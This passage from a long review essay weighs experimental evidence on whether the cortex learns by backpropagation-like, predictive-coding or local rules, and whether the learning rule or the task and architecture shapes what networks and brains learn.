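| changes in activity, as in the temporal-derivative model | synapses that strengthen when activity rises over about 200 milliseconds, weaken when it falls, and ignore steady activity |
| dedicated error neurons, as in predictive coding | some neurons that follow the gap between prediction and outcome, and others that follow the stimulus |
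| errors passed down level by level | error information in higher areas first and in early sensory areas last |

Predictions about individual neurons were hard to test, because whether a neuron should become more or less active depends on the goal, and experimenters don't know the brain's goals. In an article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Valerio Francioni gives the example of learning the piano. Researchers could record how a student's brain activity changes as their playing improves, but they wouldn't know which neurons should become more active and which less, so they couldn't recognize a signal that pushed a neuron in the right direction.

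### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the goal themselves. They used a brain-computer interface, which converts the activity of chosen neurons directly into an effect outside the brain. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, and split them at random into two equal groups called P+ and P−. Stripes on a screen turned toward horizontal as P+ activity rose relative to P− activity, and toward vertical as it fell. If the mouse brought the stripes to horizontal within 28 seconds, it received a drop of sugar water.

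The experimenters set the difficulty so that each mouse's ordinary activity would succeed about half the time. In the January 2025 preprint, the mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The P+ neurons stayed about as active as they were originally, while the P− neurons became quieter. The two groups were intermingled in the same patch of cortex, so the mice could not have learned the task by raising or lowering activity in the whole area.

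The team then looked for a teaching signal in the apical dendrites. Activity in a neuron's dendrite and cell body nearly always rises together, so they measured how much larger or smaller each dendritic event was than the cell body's activity predicted. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the size of a dendritic event from the size of the matching event near the cell body. If the line predicted a size of 5, they counted a dendritic event of 7 as amplified and one of 3 as attenuated.

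When the stripes were turning toward the target, P+ dendrites were amplified relative to P− dendrites, and the pattern reversed when the stripes were turning away. This happened in all six mice and would be expected from a vectorized teaching signal but not from a scalar one. The effect was small, with an average gap between the groups of about 0.15 standard deviations in each case.

To test whether the mice needed these signals, the team trained a second group while using light to activate inhibitory neurons in layer 1, which suppress the apical dendrites. The difference between P+ and P− dendrites disappeared, and the mice didn't learn. They succeeded in 51% of trials in the first eight days and 56% in the next six, neither reliably better than chance. *Nature* published the results in February 2026. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Mark Harnett, who led the research, regards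 them as the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals specific to each neuron.

The suppression experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the preprint, the light also cut the rate of activity near the cell bodies to about a fifth of normal. The experimenters adjusted the task to keep the target within reach, but neurons that are rarely active may have trouble learning for other reasons. The light was also on throughout the task, so it could have disrupted the activity the mice needed to control the stripes, as well as any signal that taught them how.

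### A signal that follows the change in error

The dendritic signals also differed from those of textbook backpropagation. With the stripes at 30 degrees and the target at 90, an error signal from backpropagation would favour more P+ activity and less P− activity until the stripes reached the target, whichever way they were turning. The dendritic signals instead switched sign when the stripes changed direction. Francioni and colleagues concluded that the signals follow the rate of change of the error, not the error itself. They noted that this could fit target propagation, in which each neuron receives a desired level of activity.

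It is unclear how this kind of signal would produce useful learning. In BurstProp, dendritic excitation strengthens whichever inputs are active. If P− neurons followed that rule, their inputs would grow stronger while the stripes were turning away from the target, which would make the error worse. The same rule would help P+ neurons while the stripes were turning toward the target. The preprint reports that the signals predicted how the neurons' overall activity changed over training, so they contain some relevant information. Some other process would still have to turn them into the right changes at synapses.

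Part of the pattern also has a simpler possible explanation. The stripes turn toward the target because P+ neurons have become more active relative to P− neurons. The inputs that excite P+ neurons are likely to be stronger then, and some of them arrive at the dendrites, so the pattern could appear even if nothing in the brain had computed an error. Francioni and colleagues controlled for this by removing the part of the dendritic signal that can be predicted from the cell body's signal, and by repeating the analysis with neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions. The pattern remained in both analyses. But it also appeared in neighbouring neurons that had no effect on the stripes and tended to be active along with one group or the other. This could reflect a teaching signal that isn't perfectly targeted, or ordinary input shared by neurons with similar activity.

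The preprint leaves open whether the dendritic signals change synapses or only help control activity from moment to moment. It also leaves open where the signals come from, which could be higher areas of the cortex, chemicals such as dopamine, or local circuits.

Even if the signals teach, the experiment tests only the easiest part of credit assignment. The chosen neurons control the stripes directly through the computer, like the output units of an artificial network. The harder part is assigning credit to neurons several connections away from the output. We don't yet know whether such neurons receive the right signals, and Francioni and colleagues list whether errors pass between levels as a question for further experiments.

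### Corrections in the frontal cortex

Another 2026 experiment found that dendrites in a premotor area at the front of the mouse cortex carried information about errors during ordinary movement. Mice learned to lick a left or right spout depending on a sound. The researchers then moved both spouts to the right, so that a mouse using its old rightward lick would often hit the left spout by mistake. They imaged dendrites and cell bodies in layer 5 on alternate days.

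After about half of these mistakes, the mouse immediately tried again, aiming further right. A small subset of dendrites became strongly active when this happened, but not when the mouse gave up or licked the wrong side again. The cell bodies responded most after correct licks, and responded no differently after mistakes the mouse corrected than after mistakes it didn't. The dendritic activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the corrective lick landed, too late to have caused it.

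The timing makes it plausible that the signal is for learning. But a plain error signal should appear after every missed lick, whether or not the mouse tries again, and this one seems to combine the mistake, the intended target and the correction. The researchers did not interfere with the signal to see whether learning suffered. They also did not know how each neuron contributed to the lick, so they could not check whether the signal's sign matched the neuron's role. The experiment supports the view that dendrites carry information about performance that is missing from the cell's output, but it does not show which learning rule uses that information.

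### Synapses that respond to rising and falling activity

Recordings from dendrites show which signals reach a neuron. Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the next step, how a synapse changes, in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They used thin slices of young mouse hippocampus, which stay alive for several hours.

In the temporal-derivative model, each 200-millisecond cycle of prediction and then outcome should change the weight by

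ΔW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, the minus sign marks the prediction and the plus sign marks the outcome. The experimenters set both neurons to low or high activity in each half of the cycle. They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a matching weak or strong current into the receiving cell. They repeated the cycle ten times, and about half an hour later they measured how strongly the cell responded to a test pulse.

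If both neurons follow the intended rates exactly, the model and a simple Hebbian rule make very different predictions. The Hebbian column below is the product of the two neurons' rates in the first half of the cycle plus their product in the second half. The derivative column is the second product minus the first.

| Rates in the two halves | Hebbian total | Temporal derivative | Measured response (baseline = 100) |
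|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 3,125 | +1,875 | 142 ± 15 (12 cells) |
| 50, then 25 | 3,125 | −1,875 | 73 ± 10 (18 cells) |
| 25 throughout | 1,250 | 0 | 112 ± 15 (12 cells) |
| 50 throughout | 5,000 | 0 | 109 ± 8 (11 cells) |

Synapses strengthened when activity rose and weakened when it fell, although the total activity was the same in both cases. Steady activity at 50 pulses a second, which should produce the most strengthening under a Hebbian rule, had no significant effect.

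The difference between rising and falling activity is the most secure result, at 69 points with a standard error of about 18. The difference between rising activity and the steady 25 condition is less certain, at only 30 points with a standard error of about 21. A larger experiment could still find that steady activity strengthens synapses somewhat. The receiving cells also often fired more slowly than intended, so the rates in the table describe the stimulation more accurately than the cells' actual firing.

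O'Reilly treats this experiment as direct support for the chemical part of the theory. It shows that synapses can respond to the direction of a change in activity over 200 milliseconds, an unusual property that the model predicted. But the electrodes imposed the changes, so the slices contained no predictions, outcomes or errors. For the model to work in a living cortex, changes in activity must also represent errors and reach each neuron through feedback connections of suitable strength.

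In an awake animal, activity rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as a light coming on or the animal turning its head. The synapses would have to learn mainly from changes between a prediction and its outcome, and nobody has yet shown that they do. The experiment was also done in the hippocampus, so the same test still needs to be done in the neocortex.

The slice result and the dendritic result involve changes over time in different quantities, so neither confirms the other. In the slices, a neuron's own activity changed within a fifth of a second, whereas in the mice controlling the stripes, the experimenters measured whether the task error rose or fell over two-second windows.

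### Searching for gradients in human brains

Experiments on a few neurons cannot show whether errors travel from one level of the cortex to the next. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in recordings of whole human brains. Earlier research had found that the activity of artificial vision networks predicts the brain's responses to the same images, and Raugel and colleagues asked whether the networks' gradients do too.

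The researchers used DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. For each image, they computed the activity in each of the model's 12 layers and the gradient that backpropagation sends back to that layer. They then fitted a linear model to predict people's brain responses from these numbers and tested it on new images. One dataset contained functional MRI recordings, which show where activity changes but are slow, from eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes. The other contained magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people who viewed 22,500 images. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and gives much better timing.

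If the cortex sends gradients downward through feedback connections, the model's gradients should predict brain responses, and do so later than its forward activity does. Gradients for the model's deepest layers should appear first, in higher visual areas, and those for its shallowest layers last, in early visual areas.

The gradients predicted brain responses even after Raugel and colleagues accounted for what the forward activity already explained. This extra match was strongest in higher visual areas, between about 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But the gradients did not match the brain in the order expected from backpropagation. For forward activity, deeper layers matched areas further from V1, with a correlation of 0.35 between layer depth and distance. For gradients, the correlation was −0.27, so early visual areas tended to match the gradients of deep layers. In the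 MEG data, forward activity from shallow layers matched the brain earlier than forward activity from deep layers. The gradients of all layers matched best at the same time, when the last layer's forward activity also matched best. The team found similar patterns in seven other vision models, including ones trained with labels or captions.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that deep networks and brains may share much of what they represent but probably learn it by fundamentally different mechanisms. The data don't support a conclusion this strong, mostly because the participants did not have to learn a new visual skill. They looked at pictures or, in the MRI experiment, judged whether they had seen each one before, and any one picture may have changed their visual cortex very little. If feedback errors are strong only during learning, the recordings may contain few of them.

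Gradients also depend on the objective, and nobody knows the objective of the visual cortex. DINOv3 is trained to make the output of one copy of the network match that of another, slowly changing copy. For models trained to classify images, the team used an objective based on how well an image matched a caption. A brain that used exact backpropagation with a different objective would produce different gradients and might fail this test. Even within DINOv3, the extra match from gradients rose until about 10,000 training steps and then declined as the model approached its final state.

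The linear mapping could also make it look as if the brain computes gradients when it doesn't. The gradients for one image contain about four million numbers, which the team compressed to 300 before fitting the model. Those numbers depend on the picture as well as on the error. An image that produces an unusual gradient might also be surprising or memorable to a person, and surprise or memory could cause the late responses in higher visual areas. The extra match is therefore poor evidence that the brain computes gradients, though the missing order doesn't fully rule that out.

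The recordings were too coarse to test several of the models. Some models place the error in a neuron's apical dendrites or in bursts of spikes, but functional MRI and MEG cannot separate the dendrites from the cell body, or a burst from the same number of single spikes. The team also reduced the MEG data to one reading every 33 milliseconds, so a fast wave of feedback might look simultaneous, although these readings were frequent enough to show the order of forward activity.

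The results count most against the idea that the brain finishes a forward pass and then sends one error signal back down, level by level. They are less of a problem for models that settle into a stable state, such as equilibrium propagation, because their feedback starts to affect activity before the forward signal has finished travelling. If each area of the visual cortex has its own objective, as Marblestone and colleagues suggested, there is no reason to expect a single downward wave.

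### Inferring the rule from activity

Experimenters can also look for traces that a learning rule leaves in neural activity as an animal learns, without finding the teaching signal. To test whether this could work, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, ran what they called a virtual experiment on artificial networks whose learning rules they knew.

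In one study, researchers trained 1,056 networks on image and sound tasks with four learning rules. Two were ordinary backpropagation, with either SGD with momentum or Adam as the update method. The others were feedback alignment, which keeps its backward weights fixed, and information alignment, which trains them. During training, the researchers recorded summary statistics from each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights or activity. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics.

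The best classifier rarely confused any two rules, and it performed nearly as well on network architectures it had not seen. Most of its mistakes were confusing SGD with Adam, which uses the same gradients. It did worse when it was trained on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them, or trained on deep networks and tested on shallow ones. Both weaknesses are worrying for neuroscience, because nobody knows the brain's objective and the cortex is not built like any of these networks.

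Summary statistics of the weights identified the learning rules well under ideal conditions, but a little measurement noise made them unreliable. Statistics of activity remained more reliable when the researchers added noise and recorded from only some of the units. A blog post from Stanford AI Lab recommends recording several hundred neurons repeatedly, at widely spaced times during learning. Recordings after learning are much less useful. Nayebi and colleagues cite earlier work in which average activity from the visual cortex of adult macaques could not distinguish many classes of learning rule, even when the architecture was fixed. This is another reason to expect recordings of adults looking at pictures to reveal little about the learning rule.

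However, the classifier can only output one of the four rules it was trained on, so it would be wrong if the brain used any other rule, including one nobody has invented yet. Nayebi and colleagues left out pure Hebbian and perturbation rules because they judged that those rules train deep networks too slowly or not at all.

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, avoided this problem by predicting how activity should change under different learning rules. Their method also relies on a brain-computer interface, in which the animal's brain has no access to the weights inside the experimenter's computer. A rule that sends each neuron a tailored error needs an internal estimate of how that neuron affects the output. If the experimenter suddenly changes the computer's weights, the estimate will be wrong for a while, and learning will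 be biased in a predictable direction. A rule based on noise and reward, such as node perturbation, uses no such estimate, so on average it follows the true gradient.

For example, suppose two neurons move a cursor, A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of 0.2. The experimenter changes B's weight to 1, and the cursor now falls short of its target. A learner that still relies on the old weights would raise A's activity five times as much as B's. Both changes reduce the error, but this isn't the most direct way to reduce it. A learner that relies on noise would, on average, raise both by the same amount.

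In a full network, the predicted weight changes for the two kinds of rule are

tailored errors: ΔW_ij ∝ Σ M_ik ε_k h_j

noise and reward: ΔW_ij ∝ Σ D_ki ε_k h_j

Here ε is the error in the cursor's position, h_j is the activity of the sending neuron, D holds the computer's true weights, and M is the brain's estimate of them. The sums run over the cursor's directions of movement and over moments during learning.

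Experimenters can see how activity changes from one moment to the next, but not the weights. Portes and colleagues estimate how activity changes before and after learning, then check whether the difference points in the direction that M or D predicts. In simulations of a motor cortex relearning a cursor task, this method identified the learning rule.

So far this has worked only in simulation. It assumes that all the learning happens in connections within the recorded network. It also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, because uneven noise biases reward learning too. Experimenters would have to estimate M from data, and Portes and colleagues show how they could do this. Their test would complement the experiment with the stripes, because it looks at how activity changes over training and does not depend on interpreting a dendritic signal.

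### Which rules still fit

A rule that relies only on a shared reward signal now has the most evidence against it, at least in the patch of cortex that Francioni and colleagues studied. Such a rule can make one group of neurons more active and another less, as node perturbation does, but it doesn't explain why the groups' dendrites would receive opposite signals. Reward signals could still contribute. The preprint names dopamine as a possible source of the dendritic signals, and a shared signal could control when synapses learn while a tailored one determines how they change.

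Feedback alignment with fixed connections also fits poorly. It works in artificial networks because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback. In the stripes experiment, the computer controlled the link between neurons and screen, so that link could not adapt. Neurons were randomly assigned to be P+ or P−, so fixed feedback would have had the wrong sign for about half of them. If the dendritic signals are teaching signals, the feedback must have adapted to each neuron's role during the task.

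In the slice experiment, the same amount of activity strengthened synapses when it came in one order and weakened them when it came in the other, which conflicts with Hebbian rules based on total activity. Hebbian learning could still operate elsewhere or under other conditions. Some fast learning may not involve errors in this sense. Jang and colleagues cite recent evidence that something like BTSP, the rapid storage process that creates place cells in the hippocampus, also occurs in layer 5 of the neocortex. They suggest that neurons there use it to adapt quickly to current needs while slower, error-driven learning continues. The neurons that controlled the stripes were also in layer 5, so some of the mice's learning could have been of this fast kind.

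These experiments test predictive coding least directly, because none of them tested for separate populations of error neurons. In many recordings, neurons respond less to expected events than to unexpected ones, as error neurons would. Jang and colleagues argue that ordinary adaptation, in which neurons respond less to continued stimulation, could explain this, and that there is no significant evidence for the separate pathways that predictive coding requires. They favour a rival theory, so others may weigh the evidence differently.

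Several learning rules remain compatible with the findings above. Models in which dendrites carry error signals predicted where teaching signals would arrive and that they would be tailored to each neuron, but these models still need to explain why the signals follow the change in error. Target propagation may explain that better. The temporal-derivative model predicted how synapses respond to changes in activity, although this has not yet been shown in the neocortex. Versions of predictive coding also remain possible, and the cortex may use more than one rule.

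The most important test for backpropagation would be whether a neuron's teaching signal depends on the strength of later synapses. In the chain of two weights, the signal for w1 depends on w2 and reverses if w2 changes sign. An experimenter could let one group of neurons control a screen and record from a second group that affects the screen only through its connections to the first. If the cortex approximates backpropagation, the teaching signal in each neuron of the second group should grow with the strength of its connections to the neurons that control the screen, and reverse if those connections are inhibitory. Recordings so far show signals that depend on a neuron's direct effect on the result, but none has tested whether they also depend on its effect through other neurons.

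## The case that task, data and architecture decide what is learned

Disagreements about how the cortex learns would matter less if most workable learning rules led to the same result. A network trained by backpropagation could then learn much the same algorithm as a brain that uses another rule, given similar tasks, experience and wiring. On this view, the learning rule affects how quickly a system learns and how much computation it needs, but has little effect on what it learns.

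### Training signals as the neglected factor

Adam Marblestone, who led the 2016 work on the brain's many objectives, makes a related argument in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, which are the losses and rewards a system learns from. He thinks modern AI has "substantially mastered" the first two, while the third remains underexplored.

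The essay builds on a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and hippocampus, can do little at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. The learning subsystems of squirrels and humans have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering subsystems train them on different things.

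The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can reward things that evolution never encountered. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels shame, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learning subsystem. A learned concept can then trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, each tied to its own signal.

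Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put most of its species-specific detail into the teaching signals and left the cortex as a general-purpose learner.

Comparing squirrels with humans is like changing the training signal while keeping the learning rule the same, so it can show that the signal matters but not whether a different rule would have produced a different mind. Marblestone's claim that AI has mastered learning rules is also mainly about performance. Engineers can treat two rules as interchangeable if they give equally good results, even if the resulting networks work differently inside.

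### Why different methods might find the same function

One theoretical argument starts from the fact that a large network usually has an enormous number of weight settings that fit its training data. If most of those settings compute simple functions, almost any method that fits the data will probably learn a simple function.

A single unit can show how this works. Suppose it receives a number x and outputs "yes" if w × x + b is above zero, and "no" otherwise. Its training data give "yes" as the right answer for 1 and 2, and don't include 3 or 4. One way to train it is to draw w and b at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and keep only the settings that give the right answers for 1 and 2. Another is to start from one random setting and make tiny corrections for whichever of the two numbers it still gets wrong, until both answers are right.

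| Answers for 3 and 4 | Random settings that fit | Tiny corrections until the first fit |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 92% | 70% |
| no, no | 5% | 29% |
| yes, no | 3% | 1% |

Both methods usually arrive at the simplest function, which always answers "yes", because it takes up most of the space of settings that fit. The second method arrives there less often because it stops at the edge of that space, where the unit may only just answer "yes" for 2 and therefore answers "no" for 3. If gradient descent with the usual classification loss continues after the answers are right, the unit always ends up answering "yes" for all four numbers.

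Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a similar comparison for real networks. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies from different random weights on a two-category task. They stopped each run once the network classified all the training examples correctly, then recorded its answers on a test set, counting each distinct list of answers as one function. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each list, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

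The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on datasets including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Some functions that fit the training data were hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others, and the probable ones tended to be simple and accurate on new examples. Adam and three other update methods gave slightly different distributions from SGD, but the same functions dominated. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn simple functions mainly because of how weights map to functions, a mapping that exists before any training.

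Other researchers tested methods that do not use gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) reports that the VGG13 network generalized far better than a linear model with each of 13 training methods, including two that do not follow the gradient. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights until a network happened to classify every training example correctly. These networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained with SGD. If random guessing works this well, the main advantage of a good learning rule could be that it fits the training data in a reasonable time.

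However, Chiang and colleagues showed this only for very small training sets, where guessing is feasible. If a random network had an even chance of getting each example right, fitting 20 examples would take about a million guesses, and fitting 40 would take about a trillion. Real networks need fewer guesses than this, but the number still grows quickly.

Later results were mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines the "volume hypothesis", the idea that guessing generalizes as well as gradient descent. It studies matrix factorization, which resembles the two-weight chain but has a matrix in place of each weight. The paper proves that guessing generalizes worse as the layers get wider, and that gradient descent is better in this case. But guessing improves with more layers. Modern networks are both wide and deep, so the question remains open for them.

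Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns a network's answers, not how it computes them. In the maze experiment, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse make the same moves whenever the cheese is in the corner, so on those mazes they would count as one function. Mingard and colleagues tested only update methods that use backpropagation's gradients, so their results bear more directly on the choice between SGD and Adam than on the choice between backpropagation and a rule that a brain might use.

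### Grid cells under two learning rules

Researchers can test the idea more directly by training networks on the same task with different learning rules and comparing the activity inside them. One well-studied example involves grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire at many places in a room, which together form a regular hexagonal pattern. Several groups have found similar patterns in recurrent networks trained by backpropagation through time (BPTT) on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

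In *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024) obtained the patterns with a local rule. They first trained a predictive coding network of 256 units to reproduce the activity of 512 simulated place cells at 900 locations, and many units developed hexagonal patterns. Their second network did path integration for a simulated animal wandering around a square room, and also had to predict its own activity from one moment to the next. It developed hexagonal patterns too, as networks trained with BPTT do, and it still developed them when it received no information about the animal's velocity.

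The patterns in the first network disappeared when Tang and colleagues stopped requiring sparse activity, with most units silent at any moment. They also disappeared when activity could fall below zero, even though the learning rule was the same in every case. Non-negative principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in data without a network, produces hexagons from the same inputs. In this example, the inputs and the constraints on activity seem to matter more than the learning rule.

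The example is less independent than it looks, though. Tang and colleagues gave the simulated place cells a response shape that earlier work had shown to produce hexagons in recurrent networks. They also proved that their rule for the moving animal approximates truncated BPTT, which carries errors back through only a limited number of steps, so the two rules should give similar results. Earlier models produced grid cells with Hebbian or spike-timing rules, which differ more from BPTT, but those models were specialised for grid cells.

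The match was also incomplete, because non-negative principal component analysis produced hexagonal patterns with several spacings, as the brain does, but the first predictive coding network did not.

### Comparisons with recordings from monkeys

Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025), in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, trained recurrent networks by either BPTT or e-prop, the rule that keeps one eligibility trace per synapse, and compared them with neural recordings from monkeys. The networks learned versions of two tasks that the monkeys had performed during the recordings. In one, the monkeys reached in different directions. In the other, they judged either the colour or the motion of some dots, depending on the context.

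To compare a network with a monkey, Liu and colleagues treated the activity of all the units at one moment as a point in space, so that a whole trial traces out a path. They then rotated the network's paths to fit the monkey's as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch, which is called the Procrustes distance:

θ = min over Q of arccos( ⟨H, GQ⟩ / (‖H‖ ‖G‖) )

Here H is the network's activity, G is the monkey's, and Q is a rotation or reflection. The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results, and the double bars mean overall size. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1.57 (a right angle in radians) is no match.

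Networks usually come to resemble recordings more closely as they get better at the task, so Liu and colleagues compared the rules at the same accuracy. They also varied the size of the weights at the start of training. These are the distances for the reaching task:

| Initial weights, relative to default | Untrained network | Trained by BPTT | Trained by e-prop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.565 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
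| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.423 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.407 |
| 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.428 | 0.432 |

The distance to the monkey data never differed by more than 0.014 between the two rules, while the choice of initial weights changed it by up to 0.063. An untrained network with default weights was almost as close to the data as a trained network that had started from zero. Two other measures of similarity also showed no significant difference between the rules.

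The gap was larger on a third set of recordings. The distance was 0.395 for BPTT, 0.442 for e-prop and 0.538 for untrained networks, so e-prop achieved about two thirds of BPTT's improvement. The results varied enough between runs that this gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the rules as equivalent on every task.

Liu and colleagues also tested node perturbation and evolutionary strategies, which learn from random variation instead of calculating a gradient. At the same accuracy, networks trained these ways matched the recordings less closely. So the learning rule did matter in this experiment when the rules differed enough.

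E-prop may match BPTT because the two are so similar. Liu and colleagues describe e-prop as BPTT with smaller steps plus some error, and reducing BPTT's step size brought its networks closer to those trained by e-prop. In the humanoid robot experiment, Atwi and colleagues found that the two rules' updates pointed in almost the same direction, even when the simulated neurons worked at a range of speeds. These comparisons support the idea that a brain with a good approximation of the gradient would learn much the same things as a network with the exact gradient. They are less informative about a brain whose learning rule does not follow the gradient closely.

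In October 2026, Lin and colleagues ran the colour-or-motion comparison with their nonlinear version of direct feedback alignment. Among accurate networks, those trained with their method had activity consistently closer to the monkeys' than those trained by BPTT. So following the gradient more exactly does not guarantee more brain-like activity. But Lin and colleagues averaged only three runs on one dataset, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of initial weights could matter as much as the learning rule.

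### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

If architecture largely determines how closely a network resembles the brain, even an untrained network should resemble it to some extent. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, compared untrained copies of a small convolutional network with copies trained by backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). The comparison used brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. For every pair of pictures, Leutenegger measured how differently the network responded to the two and how differently a brain area did, then correlated the two sets of differences.

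In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network scored 0.053, compared with 0.022 for backpropagation and 0.009 for feedback alignment. In an area that responds to objects, most of the trained networks beat the untrained one, but the data were not enough to tell the trained networks apart. Taken at face value, these results suggest that architecture accounts for the early stages of vision, and that the later stages need training but not a particular learning rule.

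A second paper, Leutenegger's *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), followed the networks during training and reported that one pass through the training images removed 90% of backpropagation's match with V1, but only 25% of predictive coding's. This would have been evidence that the learning rule matters and that local rules preserve more of the brain-like structure. In August 2026, Leutenegger withdrew the claim because a software error had left the layers that normalise activity in the wrong mode when the predictive coding and STDP networks were tested. With the error fixed, predictive coding lost more of its match with V1 than backpropagation did.

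The predictive coding network was also a poor test of predictive coding. Its first layer moved only about 2% from its initial weights during training, and its third layer did not change. In both the predictive coding and STDP networks, the local rule trained only the convolutional layers, while backpropagation trained the layers that turned their activity into an answer. The networks in the first paper also differed in accuracy, with the backpropagation network classifying 75% of test images correctly, compared with 57% for predictive coding and STDP and 39% for feedback alignment.

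In November, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) explained why the untrained network had appeared to match V1 better than the trained one. Each voxel, a small block of tissue in the scan, has its own typical level of response to any picture. Unless the analysis subtracts this shared pattern, two pictures can look alike simply because both produced strong responses. The untrained network's similarities between pictures depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did, which inflated its match to V1. Subtracting the shared pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

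The explanation also held in a second dataset of eight people. The untrained network scored worse than the backpropagation network for all eight under the dataset's usual normalisation, and better for all eight when Leutenegger used the raw responses.

Leutenegger also ran a different test, predicting each voxel's response from the network's activity. The network trained by backpropagation did better than the untrained one in both datasets. In the first dataset, it also did better than the networks trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

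The untrained network still led in one analysis of the first dataset that used a different measure of distance, but it did not lead in the second dataset. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that architecture alone explains the match with early visual cortex. They also don't show that backpropagation is the most brain-like rule, because the networks differed so much in accuracy.

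### What similarity scores leave out

Leutenegger's correction shows how easily a choice of analysis can reverse a ranking, and other similarity scores have related problems. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it until it scored highly against recordings from monkeys. With some measures, the score came close to its maximum while the adjusted data still lacked task information present in the recordings. For the same recordings, the score at which the adjusted data captured most of the task information could be below 0.5 on one measure and almost 1 on another. When Cloos and colleagues compared real networks with the recordings, which networks were closest depended on the measure.

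The Procrustes distance did better than most of the other measures because it gives more weight to weaker patterns in the activity. Liu and colleagues' main comparison is therefore more trustworthy than one that used only the other measures.

But any comparison of activity can miss a difference in the algorithm. In the maze, a network that searches for a route and a network that follows rules of thumb would both have to represent the walls and the mouse's position, so most of their activity could match even though they choose the next step differently. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to alter the network's plans by changing its internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

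The tasks in these experiments also leave little room for different algorithms. The networks reached in a direction, made judgments about dots, kept track of a position or sorted small pictures into ten categories, and they were small by current standards. A simple task may have only one good solution that a small network can find, in which case we would expect different learning rules to reach it. Their agreement is weaker evidence about tasks where a collection of heuristics and a search circuit could both score well.

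## The case that the learning rule also decides what is learned

A learning rule can most affect what a network learns when the training data allow several good solutions, which may not be true of simple tasks. A unit with two weights and a single training example has infinitely many solutions, and it is small enough that we can work out which one each rule reaches.

### One training example, three solutions

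Suppose the unit multiplies its two inputs by the weights w1 and w2 and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs (2, 1) and the target 2, so training has to find weights that satisfy 2·w1 + w2 = 2. Both weights start at 0.0001.

Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w1 rises twice as fast as w2, and training ends near w1 = 0.80 and w2 = 0.40. A proportional rule multiplies each of these changes by the current size of the weight, so with small steps w1 grows at twice the percentage rate of w2. By the time the output is correct, w1 has grown about 10,000-fold, to 0.995, and w2 only about 100-fold, to 0.01. An equal-step rule moves both weights by the same amount, as Adam does on its first step, and ends with both near 0.67.

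| Rule | w1 | w2 | Answer to (2, 1) | Answer to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Proportional | 0.995 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Equal steps | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |

All three fit the training example perfectly, but they give different outputs for the new input (0, 1). The data, objective, architecture and starting weights were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the rule. The proportional rule, like every rule that steadily reduces the error, counts as gradient descent under a suitable measure of distance, but it still reached a different solution.

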